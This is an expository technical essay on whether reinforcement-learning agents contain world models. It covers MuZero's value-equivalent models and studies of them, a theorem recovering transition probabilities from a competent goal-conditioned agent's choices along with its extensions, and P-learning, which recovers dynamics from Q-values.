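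Grimm and colleagues prove that, for a simplified version of MuZero's loss and under a smoothness assumption, reducing the loss also reduces an upper bound on the model's error in proper value equivalence. But the result covers only the policy currently generating the training data, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires proper value equivalence for all deterministic policies. In their experiments, adding a loss for the values of the agent's earlier policies slightly improved MuZero's median Atari score.

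### Equal rewards in the five rooms

Suppose rooms 4 and 5 both give a reward of 10, and the agent's model stores the reward for each room. The model wrongly predicts that room 2 leads to room 5 instead of room 4, but is otherwise correct.

This model gives every policy its correct value. Going on from room 2 is worth 10 whether it leads to room 4 or room 5, so room 1 is worth 9 whichever way the agent goes. The model is therefore proper value equivalent with respect to all policies, even though it is wrong about the building.

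Ordinary value equivalence can reveal the mistake if V contains a function that gives the two rooms different values. For example, if the function is 1 in room 4 and 0 elsewhere, the one-step update for room 2 is 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9 with the true transitions and 10 with the model's. No policy has this function as its value function, because the episode ends in room 4 and every policy therefore has value 0 there. The mistake would also show if the agent had other goals for which the two rooms differed in value.

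A problem arises when someone removes the reward from room 5. The agent starts in room 3, walks into room 5, finds no reward and updates its record of that room. It then returns to room 1 and plans again.

| Model of the building | Left, Right with equal rewards | Left, Right once room 5 is empty | Choice in room 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9, 9 | 9, 0 | Left, which earns 10 |
| Room 2 leads to room 5 | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | no preference |
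| Rooms 2 and 3 have each other's destinations | 9, 9 | 0, 9 | Right, which earns nothing |

If the model is wrong about one door, the agent sees no value in either direction and can only guess, and if it is wrong about both, the agent confidently walks into the empty room. In both cases, the agent fails a reward revaluation that even the successor representation would pass, although it plans before it moves and has an accurate record of the rewards.

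MuZero predicts a reward for each latent state and action instead of storing one for each room, and it learns about a changed reward only through further training. It could still make a similar mistake. While the rewards are equal, rooms 2 and 3 have the same value and future rewards, so the losses don't penalize using one latent state for both. Training on the lower reward for moving on from room 3 would then also lower the predicted reward for moving on from room 2, until further training gave the rooms separate latent states.

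### What researchers found in the learned model

The theory describes what MuZero's losses permit, but a trained network may learn more than they require. The main studies of what it does learn date from 2021 to 2024 and concern relatively small agents. In an early one, *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The real state is the car's position and velocity, and the latent state had only four or eight numbers, so they could plot how the two were related.

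The encoder had largely recovered the grid of positions and velocities, although none of the losses required it to. It had also distorted the grid so that states were close together if the car could move between them quickly. Two states with similar positions and velocities were far apart if getting from one to the other took a long detour.

The researchers then traced the same sequence of actions through the latent space in two ways. In one, they encoded each real observation along the route. In the other, they encoded only the first observation and used the dynamics function to predict the later latent states. The two paths would coincide if the predicted states matched the encoded ones, but in repeated runs they diverged, with the predicted path in a quite different region of the latent space.

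The predictions can still be right despite the mismatch, since two different latent states can produce the same rewards, values and moves. To test the predictions, de Vries and colleagues gave the agents a real observation only once every several steps. All the agents still solved the task with an observation every ten steps, although they had been trained to predict only three steps ahead. MuZero thus seems to have represented observed and predicted situations differently, but its representations of predicted situations were good enough to act on for a while.

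De Vries and colleagues added a loss that pulled each predicted latent state towards the encoding of the observation that followed. This sped up learning in MountainCar but not in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. One blindfolded agent trained this way solved MountainCar with a gap of 200 steps, though the test was run only once. EfficientZero, a later version of MuZero for learning from little data, uses a similar loss, so the claim that nothing ties the latent state to reality applies to the original MuZero but not to all its successors.

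Guei, Ju and colleagues (*Demystifying MuZero Planning*, 2024) attached a decoder that turned MuZero's latent states back into boards and screens. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the decoded predictions followed the real game even over long sequences of moves, with some blurred stones. In Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, they stayed close for about five steps, the length of the sequences used in training, and then deteriorated. Small moving objects such as the ball and the ghosts blurred first. Guei and colleagues conclude that MuZero plays well despite such errors because its search compensates for them, although very large searches make its play worse.

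Their agents differ slightly from the original MuZero because the decoder was part of the training, and its loss rewarded latent states that preserved the picture. The results show how well a MuZero model can track a game when its training encourages this, but not how much information it would keep otherwise. The decoder had little overall effect on how well the agents played, so keeping the extra information was at least compatible with good planning.

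### Accuracy away from the agent's own play

A model can represent the screen imprecisely and still be value equivalent. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested the predicted values directly. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander (a spacecraft-landing task) and 20 on Breakout. For a given state and sequence of actions, they compared the discounted rewards the model predicted with those the environment would give.

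When the actions came from the agent's own policy, the predictions were almost perfect over short horizons. The errors grew as the horizon approached the number of steps used in training, which was ten in the first two tasks and five in Breakout. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected its data.

The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence of actions, the larger the error in the model's predicted value for it. He et al. tested this on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other tasks. They also used a model from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later, better policies, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander it made large errors. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search will not find a better policy if the model gives that policy the wrong value.

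One experiment tested how far the model could guide a search on its own. It replaced the learned prior with an equal prior for every action, and the learned value estimates with random play inside the model. In Cart Pole, this search did much worse than the same search with the true dynamics. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. With the learned prior restored, planning improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

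The prior seems to save time, as it does in AlphaZero, and to keep the search among actions for which the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, the sequences that the search explored had smaller value errors with the learned prior than with a uniform one. He et al. suggest that the model may help mainly by giving the network a richer way to compute values and policies, rather than by discovering better plans. This is speculation that goes beyond the experiment, since MuZero normally searches with its value estimates in place. But the measured errors match the theory that MuZero's loss constrains the model only for the policy that generates its data.

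### How much the search contributes

If the model is reliable only near the agent's usual behaviour, search might add little when the agent acts. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured this on eight tasks: three video games (Ms. Pacman, Minipacman and Hero), the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go, and three simulated control tasks (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). They trained versions of MuZero that used the full search for some purposes but not for others. On their scale, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is the score of full MuZero.

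| Full search provides training targets | Full search picks moves during training | Full search picks moves in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no, one step only | no | no | 46.7% |
| yes | no | no | 68.5% |
| no, one step only | yes | no | 66.7% |
| yes | yes | no | 90.3% |
| yes | yes | yes | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training, by providing better targets and leading the agent to more useful experience. An agent that trained with search but acted directly from its policy network still got about 90% of the full score. Search at test time helped a lot only in Acrobot and Go.

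So in most of these tasks MuZero resembled Dyna, because planning mainly improved a policy that the agent could later use without planning. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi* contains similar evidence from larger agents. In Atari, MuZero played well with a single simulation per move, which means it chose moves from its policy alone. Its average score stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move.

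Longer searches could even lower scores. Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per move in the seven tasks other than Go, and their median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than that of agents with the usual number. They also tested Minipacman agents in unfamiliar mazes. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Search with the true simulator helped more, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained on those mazes.

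The learned values also caused errors. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of its prior, performance collapsed even with the true simulator. The simulator's predictions were perfect, so the errors came from the learned values, which were unreliable for states that the policy rarely reached. The experiment by He and colleagues complements this one, because it removed the learned values and still found large errors from the model.

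Go is the main exception. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, then tested it with up to 10 seconds. Its play kept improving with the extra time, and it matched AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules. The learned model therefore remained useful in searches about a hundred times longer than those used in training.

### Does MuZero have a world model?

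MuZero's dynamics function meets the definition of a world model at least for rewards, since it takes an action as input and predicts the reward that follows. The model is also represented, because the search uses these predictions to choose a move. The result in Go is hard to explain by memorised values alone, because to match a perfect simulator over such long searches, the model must have captured much of how stones affect one another.

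The objection is that the definition does not specify which consequences the model has to predict. In the equal-reward building, a model can predict reward perfectly and still be wrong about where a door leads. A value-equivalent model needs to represent only as much of the world as affects reward. The result of a Go game can depend on any stone on the board, so a model that predicts values along many lines of play has to keep track of most of the position. A Breakout model can ignore anything on the screen that has no effect on future points. The model's accuracy also depends on the agent's habits, as He and colleagues showed, even though the environment's rules do not.

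The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MuZero as "not just a world model" but a system for making decisions, which learns an abstract, value-equivalent model and searches inside it. In one respect, though, that model may be less than a world model. The most defensible description is that MuZero has a model of how its actions affect reward, and that this model is most accurate for courses of action close to its own play. Without further evidence, this does not justify saying that MuZero predicts what situations its actions lead to, or expecting it to adjust when the rewards change.

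MuZero also complicates the earlier ranking, where planning with a model was the strongest claim and having a recoverable model was the weakest. An agent in the equal-reward building could plan with its model before every move, even if no one could work out from that model where room 2 leads. So evidence that an agent plans is not enough to show that it contains the environment's true transition function.

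## Recovering the environment from an agent's choices

MuZero learns to maximise a single reward, so its model can be wrong about anything that does not affect that reward. An agent that has to reach many different goals has less room for error. If it reliably goes to room 4 or room 5 on request, it must be able to tell apart the doors that lead to them. *General agents contain world models* formalises this idea by proving that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, an outsider can compute an approximate transition function from its choices alone.

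### What the theorem assumes

The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the full state.

The agent has goals instead of rewards. A basic goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in a certain state, either now, at the next step, or eventually. Basic goals can form a sequence, which the agent must complete in order. Sequences can form an either-or goal, which the agent achieves by completing any one of them. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence. In the paper, these goals are written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

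In one of its examples, a maintenance robot has to deal with a broken machine. It can either repair the machine, which takes a fixed series of actions that must each have the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely each is to succeed.

The agent is goal-conditioned, so it receives the goal as an input. Its policy is deterministic and can take the whole history into account. Its competence depends on a failure rate δ between 0 and 1. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

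chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best chance that any policy could have.

For example, if the best policy would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The definition places no conditions on how the agent learned or what it contains.

### Finding a probability from a choice

The proof is a procedure that an outsider could carry out. In one version of the five rooms, going Left from room 1 leads to room 2 with probability 0.8 and to room 3 otherwise, and the agent can always walk back to room 1. The outsider does not know this probability and wants to estimate it.

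The outsider gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways, both of which involve trying Left from room 1 five times. The agent can move Left first and then reach room 2 on at most k of the five tries, or move Right first and then reach room 2 on more than k of them. The first move only shows which option the agent has chosen, and the tries start after it. The agent has no time limit for walking back to room 1, so its chance of success depends only on how often Left leads from room 1 to room 2.

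| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | Right |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | Right |
| 2 | 0.058 | 0.942 | Right |
| 3 | 0.263 | 0.737 | Right |
| 4 | 0.672 | 0.328 | Left |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | Left |

The outsider asks about each k in turn and notes where the opening move switches from Right to Left. A perfect agent switches at k = 4, so the estimate is 4/5 = 0.8. This estimate is exactly right only by luck, because with five tries it can only be a multiple of 0.2.

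The agent does not have to be perfect. Suppose its failure rate is 0.5, meaning it must succeed at least half as often as the best policy. If it went Left at k = 3, its chance of success would be at most 0.263, which is less than half of 0.737. If it went Right at k = 4, its chance would be at most 0.328, just under half of 0.672. So it must still go Right at k = 3 and switch to Left at k = 4.

The outsider needs to see only the agent's first moves, so the agent never has to make the attempts. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition function. Because each goal specifies which action to try, the procedure also covers actions that the agent would rarely choose on its own. MuZero's model was least accurate for such actions, and a successor representation may contain no information about them.

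### How accurate the recovered model is

A perfect agent switches at the median number of successes, which is never more than one standard deviation from the mean. With N tries, the mean share of successes is P, the probability the outsider wants to know, and the standard deviation of that share is √(P(1 − P)/N). An agent with a failure rate δ above zero can switch further from the median, which multiplies the possible error in the estimate of P by at most 1/√(1 − δ).

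A goal with N tries has depth n = 2N + 1, because each try consists of two basic goals (take the action, then reach or miss the next state) and the opening move adds one more. Replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem's error bound, where P̂ is the estimate:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. With n = 51, there are 25 tries, and a perfect agent would switch at 12 or 13. This gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52, so the bound can be quite loose.

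With a failure rate of 0.9, the bound at the same depth rises to 0.32, but a depth of 501 brings it down to 0.1. For any failure rate below 1, the outsider can make the error as small as they like if the agent maintains that rate on deep enough goals. The paper concludes that even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it meets the standard on very long goals.

Rare transitions are an exception. If an action leads to some state only 1% of the time, the chance that this never happens in 25 tries is 0.78. A perfect agent therefore bets on "at most 0", so the outsider's estimate is 0. At least one occurrence becomes more likely than none only at 69 tries, which requires a goal of depth 139. Below that depth, an agent can perform perfectly without distinguishing such a transition from an impossible one.

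### Agents with only immediate goals

The paper also proves that an agent does not need a model to be competent at immediate goals. Even if an agent chooses optimally for every goal of the form "be in one of these states after your next move", its choices put no limits on any single transition probability.

To prove this, the paper uses an environment in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, so any choices the outsider observes are consistent with such an environment. This holds for any values of the probabilities the actions share, so the outsider cannot rule any of them out.

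In the five-room environment, an agent that wants to be in room 2 next goes Left whether Left leads there 80% of the time and Right 20%, or Left 51% and Right 49%. Its choice shows which action is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. The goals with several tries avoid this problem because both options use the same action and differ only in the required number of successes.

### Testing the procedure on 20 states

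The paper tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of experience.

All the agents failed some goals completely, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Still, with goals of depth 50, the procedure recovered the probabilities with an average error of 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents with 10,000. The error also shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals well on average, at about the rate that the theorem gives for the worst case.

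However, these agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from experience, planned with them, and chose its opening move by comparing its estimated chances for the two options. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can recover a model that an agent was built to use. It does not test whether model-free training produces agents with a recoverable model.

The paper notes that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the procedure returns that model, whether or not it is correct. This probably explains why deeper goals eventually stopped helping much, since more tries reveal the agent's estimates more precisely but don't correct them. For agents with 500 steps of experience, increasing the depth from 10 to 600 only reduced the error from 0.171 to 0.155.

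### Random policies, hidden states and simpler goals

The original proof requires a deterministic policy, because otherwise the opening move doesn't commit the agent to one option. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. For these agents, the outsider compares the probabilities of the two opening moves and finds the value of k at which Left becomes the more likely move.

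Recovering the environment this way works only if the agent's failure rate is below one half. At a failure rate of one half, an agent could toss a coin for its opening move and then pursue the chosen option perfectly. Its chance of success would be exactly 0.5 for every k, which is at least half of the best possible chance, and its opening moves would contain no information about P. For agents with lower failure rates, the error still shrinks to zero as the number of tries grows, but the bound on the error is larger than for deterministic agents.

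A second extension covers agents that cannot see the full state. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the agent can achieve these goals by moving at random. With no time limit, it will eventually reach the right state and take the right action there. Only the first move requires any knowledge. Cifuentes points out that the agent may even achieve a goal without noticing, and that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking a long time.

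The extension also requires goals that refer to the true states. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that observes the same thing in every state could be optimal without any information about the transitions.

A third result, from Cifuentes, uses much simpler goals. With 25 tries, an either-or goal in the original proof covers every possible order of successes and failures, about 33.6 million sequences. Cifuentes's goals cover only two sequences, such as "reach s′ on the first try" or "miss s′ on t tries in a row". If P is 0.2, the probability of seven misses in a row is about 0.21, and of eight about 0.17, so a perfect agent prefers the misses for t = 7 and the success for t = 8. From this switch alone, the outsider can infer that P is between about 0.188 and 0.203. Goals that require several successes in a row narrow the range further. For deterministic agents with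 a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than the original bound's 1/√n.

### Guarantees for single transitions

The original theorem applies one failure rate to all goals up to a given depth, so an agent's worst goal determines the guarantee for the whole environment. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no imperfect agent can maintain such a standard at every depth. Suppose that an agent achieves some goal 90% as often as the best policy would. If a longer goal requires it to do the same thing seven times, returning to the start each time, its relative success falls to 0.9⁷, or 48%. With enough repetitions, it falls below any fixed standard. (The argument assumes that the agent attempts each repetition just as it would attempt the goal alone.)

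This limits the claim that deeper goals can make the recovered model arbitrarily accurate. Suppose that each extra basic goal reduces an agent's relative success by 1%, so that 1 − δ = 0.99ⁿ. For P = 0.5, the original bound then falls to a minimum of 0.12 at a depth of about 100 and rises for deeper goals. The actual error may be smaller, as the experiment with 20 states showed, but the theorem no longer guarantees a smaller error.

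Lu and colleagues therefore consider one transition at a time and require competence only at goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. Their either-or goals offer a choice between exactly k successes and exactly k + 1 successes in N tries. The two are equally likely when P = (k + 1)/(N + 1), so the choices of a perfect agent place P in one of N + 1 equal intervals. With five tries and P = 0.8, the agent switches at k = 4, so P must lie between 4/6 and 5/6, and the estimate is the midpoint, 0.75. For failure rates below one half, the error is at most

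1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

The table compares the three bounds for P = 0.5 and 25 tries.

| Failure rate δ | Original theorem | Random policies, Cifuentes | Single transitions, Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.176 | 0.019 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.189 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 0.112 | 0.206 | 0.115 |
| 0.4 | 0.129 | 0.277 | 0.596 |

The bound for single transitions is much tighter than the other two for very competent agents, but this advantage is gone by the time the failure rate reaches 0.2. More tries reduce the other two bounds towards zero but do not shrink the second term of the single-transition bound.

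Lu and colleagues determine which transitions qualify by checking whether the true probability, or a good estimate of it, lies in the range that the agent's choices imply. Because the check needs this information, the method can audit an agent only in a known environment and can't be used to learn about an unknown one. In their experiments, the recovered probabilities were much more accurate for transitions that passed the check than for others, largely because the check removes transitions for which the agent's choices imply the wrong value.

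In a more informative test, the researchers used a maze with 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed, the agent collected the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it often got stuck in loops. These agents, too, planned with a model they had learned from random movement.

### Why observing a policy is not enough

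The procedure relies on knowing that the agent is competent. Suppose an agent in the original five rooms has the goal of reaching room 4 and mistakenly goes Right. An outsider who assumes the agent is competent will wrongly conclude that Right leads towards room 4.

Lu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an agent performs worse than the outsider assumes on a set of goals, there is a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour meets the assumed standard. That model must be wrong about at least one transition by more than an amount that grows with the gap between the assumed and actual performance. The outsider cannot tell from the choices alone whether the agent is competent in the real environment or would only be competent in the false one.

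Older theorems about agents and models are open to a similar objection. Decision theorists have proved that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility according to some set of beliefs. But those beliefs need not be true. *General agents contain world models* avoids this problem by assuming that the agent succeeds in the real environment, rather than that its choices are consistent. It also criticises the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, often cited as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. According to the paper, the theorem only shows that the controller's policy is deterministic, which is true even of a policy that always takes the same action.

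### What an optimal policy for one reward contains

Most reinforcement-learning agents train on one reward, not on a large family of goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much the optimal policy for one reward reveals about the environment. They imagine an outsider who knows nothing about the transitions, considers all possible environments equally likely, and then learns which policy is optimal.

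With n states and m actions (n no longer stands for depth), there are mⁿ deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. Each of them is optimal in an equally large share of the possible environments. To see why, take an environment in which one policy is optimal and, wherever a second policy would choose differently, swap the effects of the two actions. The second policy is now optimal. This swap pairs up the environments that favour each policy, so neither policy can have a larger share. Ties are so rare that they make no difference. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possibilities to one part in mⁿ, which amounts to

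log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits.

The result is the same for every non-constant, state-dependent reward and every discount factor between 0 and 1.

With 20 states and 5 actions, a deterministic policy carries at most 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. The environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free transition probabilities, because the 20 probabilities for each state and action must sum to 1. An agent would have to be optimal for at least 41 different rewards before its policies could carry one bit per free probability.

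The 46 bits are consistent with the theorem about immediate goals because they consist of comparisons, such as which action is best in each state. A comparison can rule out many environments without limiting any single probability. Choices also reveal less than values do. In the original five rooms, the Q-learner's choice in room 1 shows only that Left is better than Right, while its four Q-values were enough to work out where every door leads.

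Harwood and colleagues assume that the policy is deterministic, has no memory and is exactly optimal. They also start by treating the transitions for different states and actions as unrelated. Real environments are usually more regular. An outsider who already knows that a building is a grid, for example, might learn most of the rest from a few of the agent's choices. So 46 bits is not a general limit on what a policy can reveal about an environment with 20 states.

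### Is there a model-free path to general agents?

*General agents contain world models* concludes that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. It argues that the theorem removes a key motivation for model-free methods, because every general agent must learn a world model, and that the theorem favours agents with an explicit one.

The theorem applies to any competent agent, however it learned, so it does not rule out model-free training. If Q-learning produced an agent that met the theorem's standard of competence, that agent would have a recoverable model of its environment. The paper presents the theorem as a guarantee that an outsider can extract a model from any sufficiently capable model-free agent, which presupposes that such agents are possible.

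The conclusion is right about one supposed advantage of model-free learning, that it needs less experience. Strehl and Li proved that an agent can learn to act well for one reward with too little experience to estimate the full transition function. The theorem rules this out for agents that are competent at all the goals in the proof. The transition probabilities can be recovered from these agents' choices, so the agents must have got that information from experience or from their designers.

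The theorem compares how much information two agents have, not how hard that information is to learn or use, so it does not show that an explicit model is the better way to reach general competence. Which method gets there with less experience or computation remains an empirical question, because neither transition functions nor value functions are always simpler.

The paper also states that it does not prove that the agent uses the model, for example to plan, or establish what the agent knows about its environment. An agent could store the right opening move for every goal in the proof and then wander at random until it has completed the tries. By the argument Cifuentes gives for hidden states, it would be as successful at these goals as any agent could be. An outsider could recover the transition function from its opening moves, even though the agent would never predict where an action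 leads.

In the terms used here, the theorem proves that competent agents have a recoverable model, the weakest of the three claims. "Contain" is defensible if it means only that the policy determines the model. *General agents need world models*, the title of the conference version (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), more easily suggests that the agent relies on a model when it acts.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent would pass both revaluation tests. It assumes that the agent can respond to a new goal, which is similar to responding to changed rewards. But it assumes that the transitions never change, so an agent could meet the standard and still go Left after rooms 2 and 3 swap destinations.

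### How realistic the goals are

The theorem's importance depends on whether agents that people would call general are competent at goals like those in the proof. Harwood and colleagues write that this class of goals "feels unnatural". Few tasks require an agent to repeat one action 25 times, count how often it has a certain result, and announce its bet on that count beforehand through an unrelated move. Most tasks also have a time limit or penalize delay.

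The maintenance robot's choice is more typical. It shows which of two strategies the robot treats as more likely to succeed, but each strategy's chance of success combines the probabilities of many transitions. An agent could judge such strategies well from their past results without information about any single transition. According to the paper, other sets of simple tasks would probably also be enough to recover the transition function, but identifying them remains future work.

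Checking that an agent is competent at these goals is difficult too. Someone would have to run the agent on the goals many times in the real environment, and every completed run with 25 tries shows the result of the same action 25 times. Counting these results would give an estimate of P without the theorem. The paper suggests that extracted models could help people oversee agents that understand their environment better than their overseers do. Those overseers would have to infer competence at the goals in the proof from success at other tasks, and the theorem does not justify that inference.

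The number of questions also grows quickly with the size of the environment. With 25 tries, the outsider can find the switch in about five questions by repeatedly halving the possible range of k. The environment with 20 states has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so recovering the whole transition function takes about 10,000 questions. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, it would take about 50 million.

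The paper does cite several existing agents of the required kind. These reinforcement-learning agents take goals in linear temporal logic as input and can pursue new ones without further training, and the paper proposes applying the procedure to them. If some of them learned without a model, this would test whether model-free training leads to opening moves that reveal the true transition probabilities, which the original experiment could not test.

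## Recovering the environment from an agent's values

An agent's values reveal more about its environment than its choices do. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 for being in room 2 after the next move. If the agent goes Left from room 1, its choice shows only that Left is more likely to lead to room 2 than Right, but its Q-value for Left is the probability that Left leads there. An outsider who can read the agent's Q-values therefore does not need goals that involve counting successes. Letcher and colleagues prove that the Q-values for enough simple goals determine the whole transition function, and introduce a method, P-learning, for computing it.

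Recovering the environment from an agent's values requires far fewer goals than recovering it from the agent's choices. In an example from Letcher and colleagues, the environment has 100 states and 10 actions. To recover its transitions from choices, the agent would have to be competent at about 10 million goals with a depth of up to 100, whereas the Q-values for 100 goals are enough. However, the outsider needs access to those values and must know the agent's policy, its discount factor and the reward for each goal.

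### Turning the Bellman equation around

Q-learning adjusts the Q-values until they satisfy the Bellman equation for a given environment, whereas P-learning holds the Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate transition function until it satisfies the same equation. At each step, the outsider picks a goal, a state and an action, and uses the candidate to predict the next state. The reward plus the discounted value of that state should match the agent's Q-value, and the outsider changes the candidate to reduce any mismatch.

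This requires no new experience, because the candidate supplies all the next states. It is also an easier learning problem than Q-learning, because P-learning keeps the Q-values fixed. In Q-learning, every update to the Q-values shifts the target for other updates.

If there are finitely many states, the problem reduces to a set of linear equations. Let r(s′, g) be the reward for entering state s′ when the goal is g, and let V(s′, g) be the value of s′ under the agent's policy for that goal. The Bellman equation is then

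Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g) ]

The outsider knows everything in this equation except the transition probabilities. The term in brackets is what entering s′ is worth for goal g, and it does not depend on where the agent came from. Call it

M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g).

For any one state and action, each goal gives an equation with the same unknown probabilities. If M is a table with a row for each goal and a column for each state, all these equations together are

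M · P(s, a) = Q(s, a)

where P(s, a) lists the probabilities of the next states and Q(s, a) lists the Q-values, one for each goal.

In a deterministic environment, P(s, a) has a 1 for one state and 0 for all others, so Q(s, a) equals that state's column in M. The outsider only has to find the matching column, which works if no two columns are the same. In a stochastic environment, Q(s, a) is a weighted average of several columns, and the outsider has to work out the weights. Only one set of weights fits if M has full rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. Full rank requires at least as many goals as states.

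If the equations have several solutions, the simplest version of P-learning settles on the one closest to its initial guess. Any parts of the solution that the goals don't determine then depend on the person who chose that guess.

### A second goal in the equal-reward building

In the building where rooms 4 and 5 both give a reward of 10, a model could be wrong about where a door leads and still give every policy its correct value. The table shows how a second goal, which gives a reward of 1 in room 4 and 0 elsewhere, removes this value equivalence. The agent follows the best policy for each goal, and the discount factor is 0.9.

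| Room entered | M for the original goal | M for the second goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |

Each room's column in M appears here as a row. With only the original goal, the Q-value of going on from room 2 is 10, which matches both room 4 and room 5. With both goals, the Q-values of going on from room 2 are (10, 1), which match only room 4. The Q-values of going on from room 3 are (10, 0), so it must lead to room 5.

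The Q-values for two goals can together identify the next room even when neither does so alone. Going Right from room 1 has a Q-value of 9 for the first goal, which leaves rooms 2 and 3 as candidates, and 0 for the second, which leaves rooms 3 and 5. Only room 3 fits both values, so it must be the next room. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) had already proposed narrowing down the next state this way for deterministic environments.

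Two goals are not enough if the building is stochastic. Suppose that Left leads to room 2 only 80% of the time and to room 3 the other 20%. Its Q-values are (9, 0.72). If the outsider knows that Left can only lead to these two rooms, the second Q-value gives the probability, since 0.72/0.9 = 0.8. Without that knowledge, the outsider can't rule out, for example, a 53% chance of staying in room 1, a 38% chance of jumping to room 4 and a 9% chance of jumping to room 5, which would produce the same two Q-values.

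### How many goals are enough

For almost every reward function, one goal is enough to recover a finite deterministic environment. Drawing each state's reward at random from a continuous range would produce two identical columns in M with probability zero. But people rarely choose rewards at random, and a single reward at the exit of a maze gives equally distant places equal values. Letcher and colleagues suggest adding a small random amount to the reward for each state. For example, if the reward in room 5 were 10.01 instead of 10, all five rooms would have different entries in M even with one goal.

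In a stochastic environment, the theorem requires at least as many goals as states. One goal for each state, with a reward only in that state, is nearly always enough. Letcher and colleagues construct a three-state environment where these goals are not enough, but only when the discount factor is exactly 1/√2.

Many environments fall between these two cases, because an action can lead to only a few states. If each action has at most N possible results and the outsider knows which ones, N − 1 goals are enough for almost every reward function. If the outsider does not know, 2N − 1 are enough.

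Continuous environments have infinitely many states, and the guarantees generally require goals that cover the whole space. In deterministic environments with d dimensions, however, 2d + 1 goals with bell-shaped rewards can be enough, provided the values vary smoothly and the agent follows the same policy for every goal.

An agent might also learn Q-values for one goal under several policies or discount factors, but these extra values cannot always replace extra goals. Suppose that an action leads to one of three rooms that the agent can never leave, and that these rooms pay 0, 1 and 2 on every step. The expected reward is 1 per step if the three rooms are equally likely, and also if the action leads to the first room half the time and the third room half the time. The Q-value is 1/(1 − γ) in both cases, whatever the policy and the discount factor. The Q-values for a goal that pays only in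 the second room would differ between the two cases. Letcher and colleagues prove that in some environments with four or more states, the same problem arises for every possible reward function.

### The price in precision

One goal can be enough only because a single exact value can distinguish arbitrarily many states. A trained network's Q-values are approximate, so the distance between the columns of M matters.

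Let Δ be the smallest distance between two columns, adding up the differences over all goals. Let ε be the largest error in the Q-values of any state and action, added up in the same way. In a deterministic environment with m actions, column matching finds every next state correctly if

ε < Δ / (2(1 + γm)).

If the agent follows the same policy for every goal, m drops out of the formula. No method can guarantee success once ε reaches Δ/2.

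In the building where the reward for room 5 is 10.01, the two closest entries are 9 for room 2 and 9.009 for room 3. With one goal there is only one policy, so the outsider can be sure of the answer if the Q-values are accurate to within 0.009/3.8, or about 0.002. Larger environments require more accurate Q-values. If there are a million states and every entry in M lies between 0 and 10, at least two entries must be within about 0.00001 of each other. Additional goals help because two states with nearly the same value for one goal may have very different values for another.

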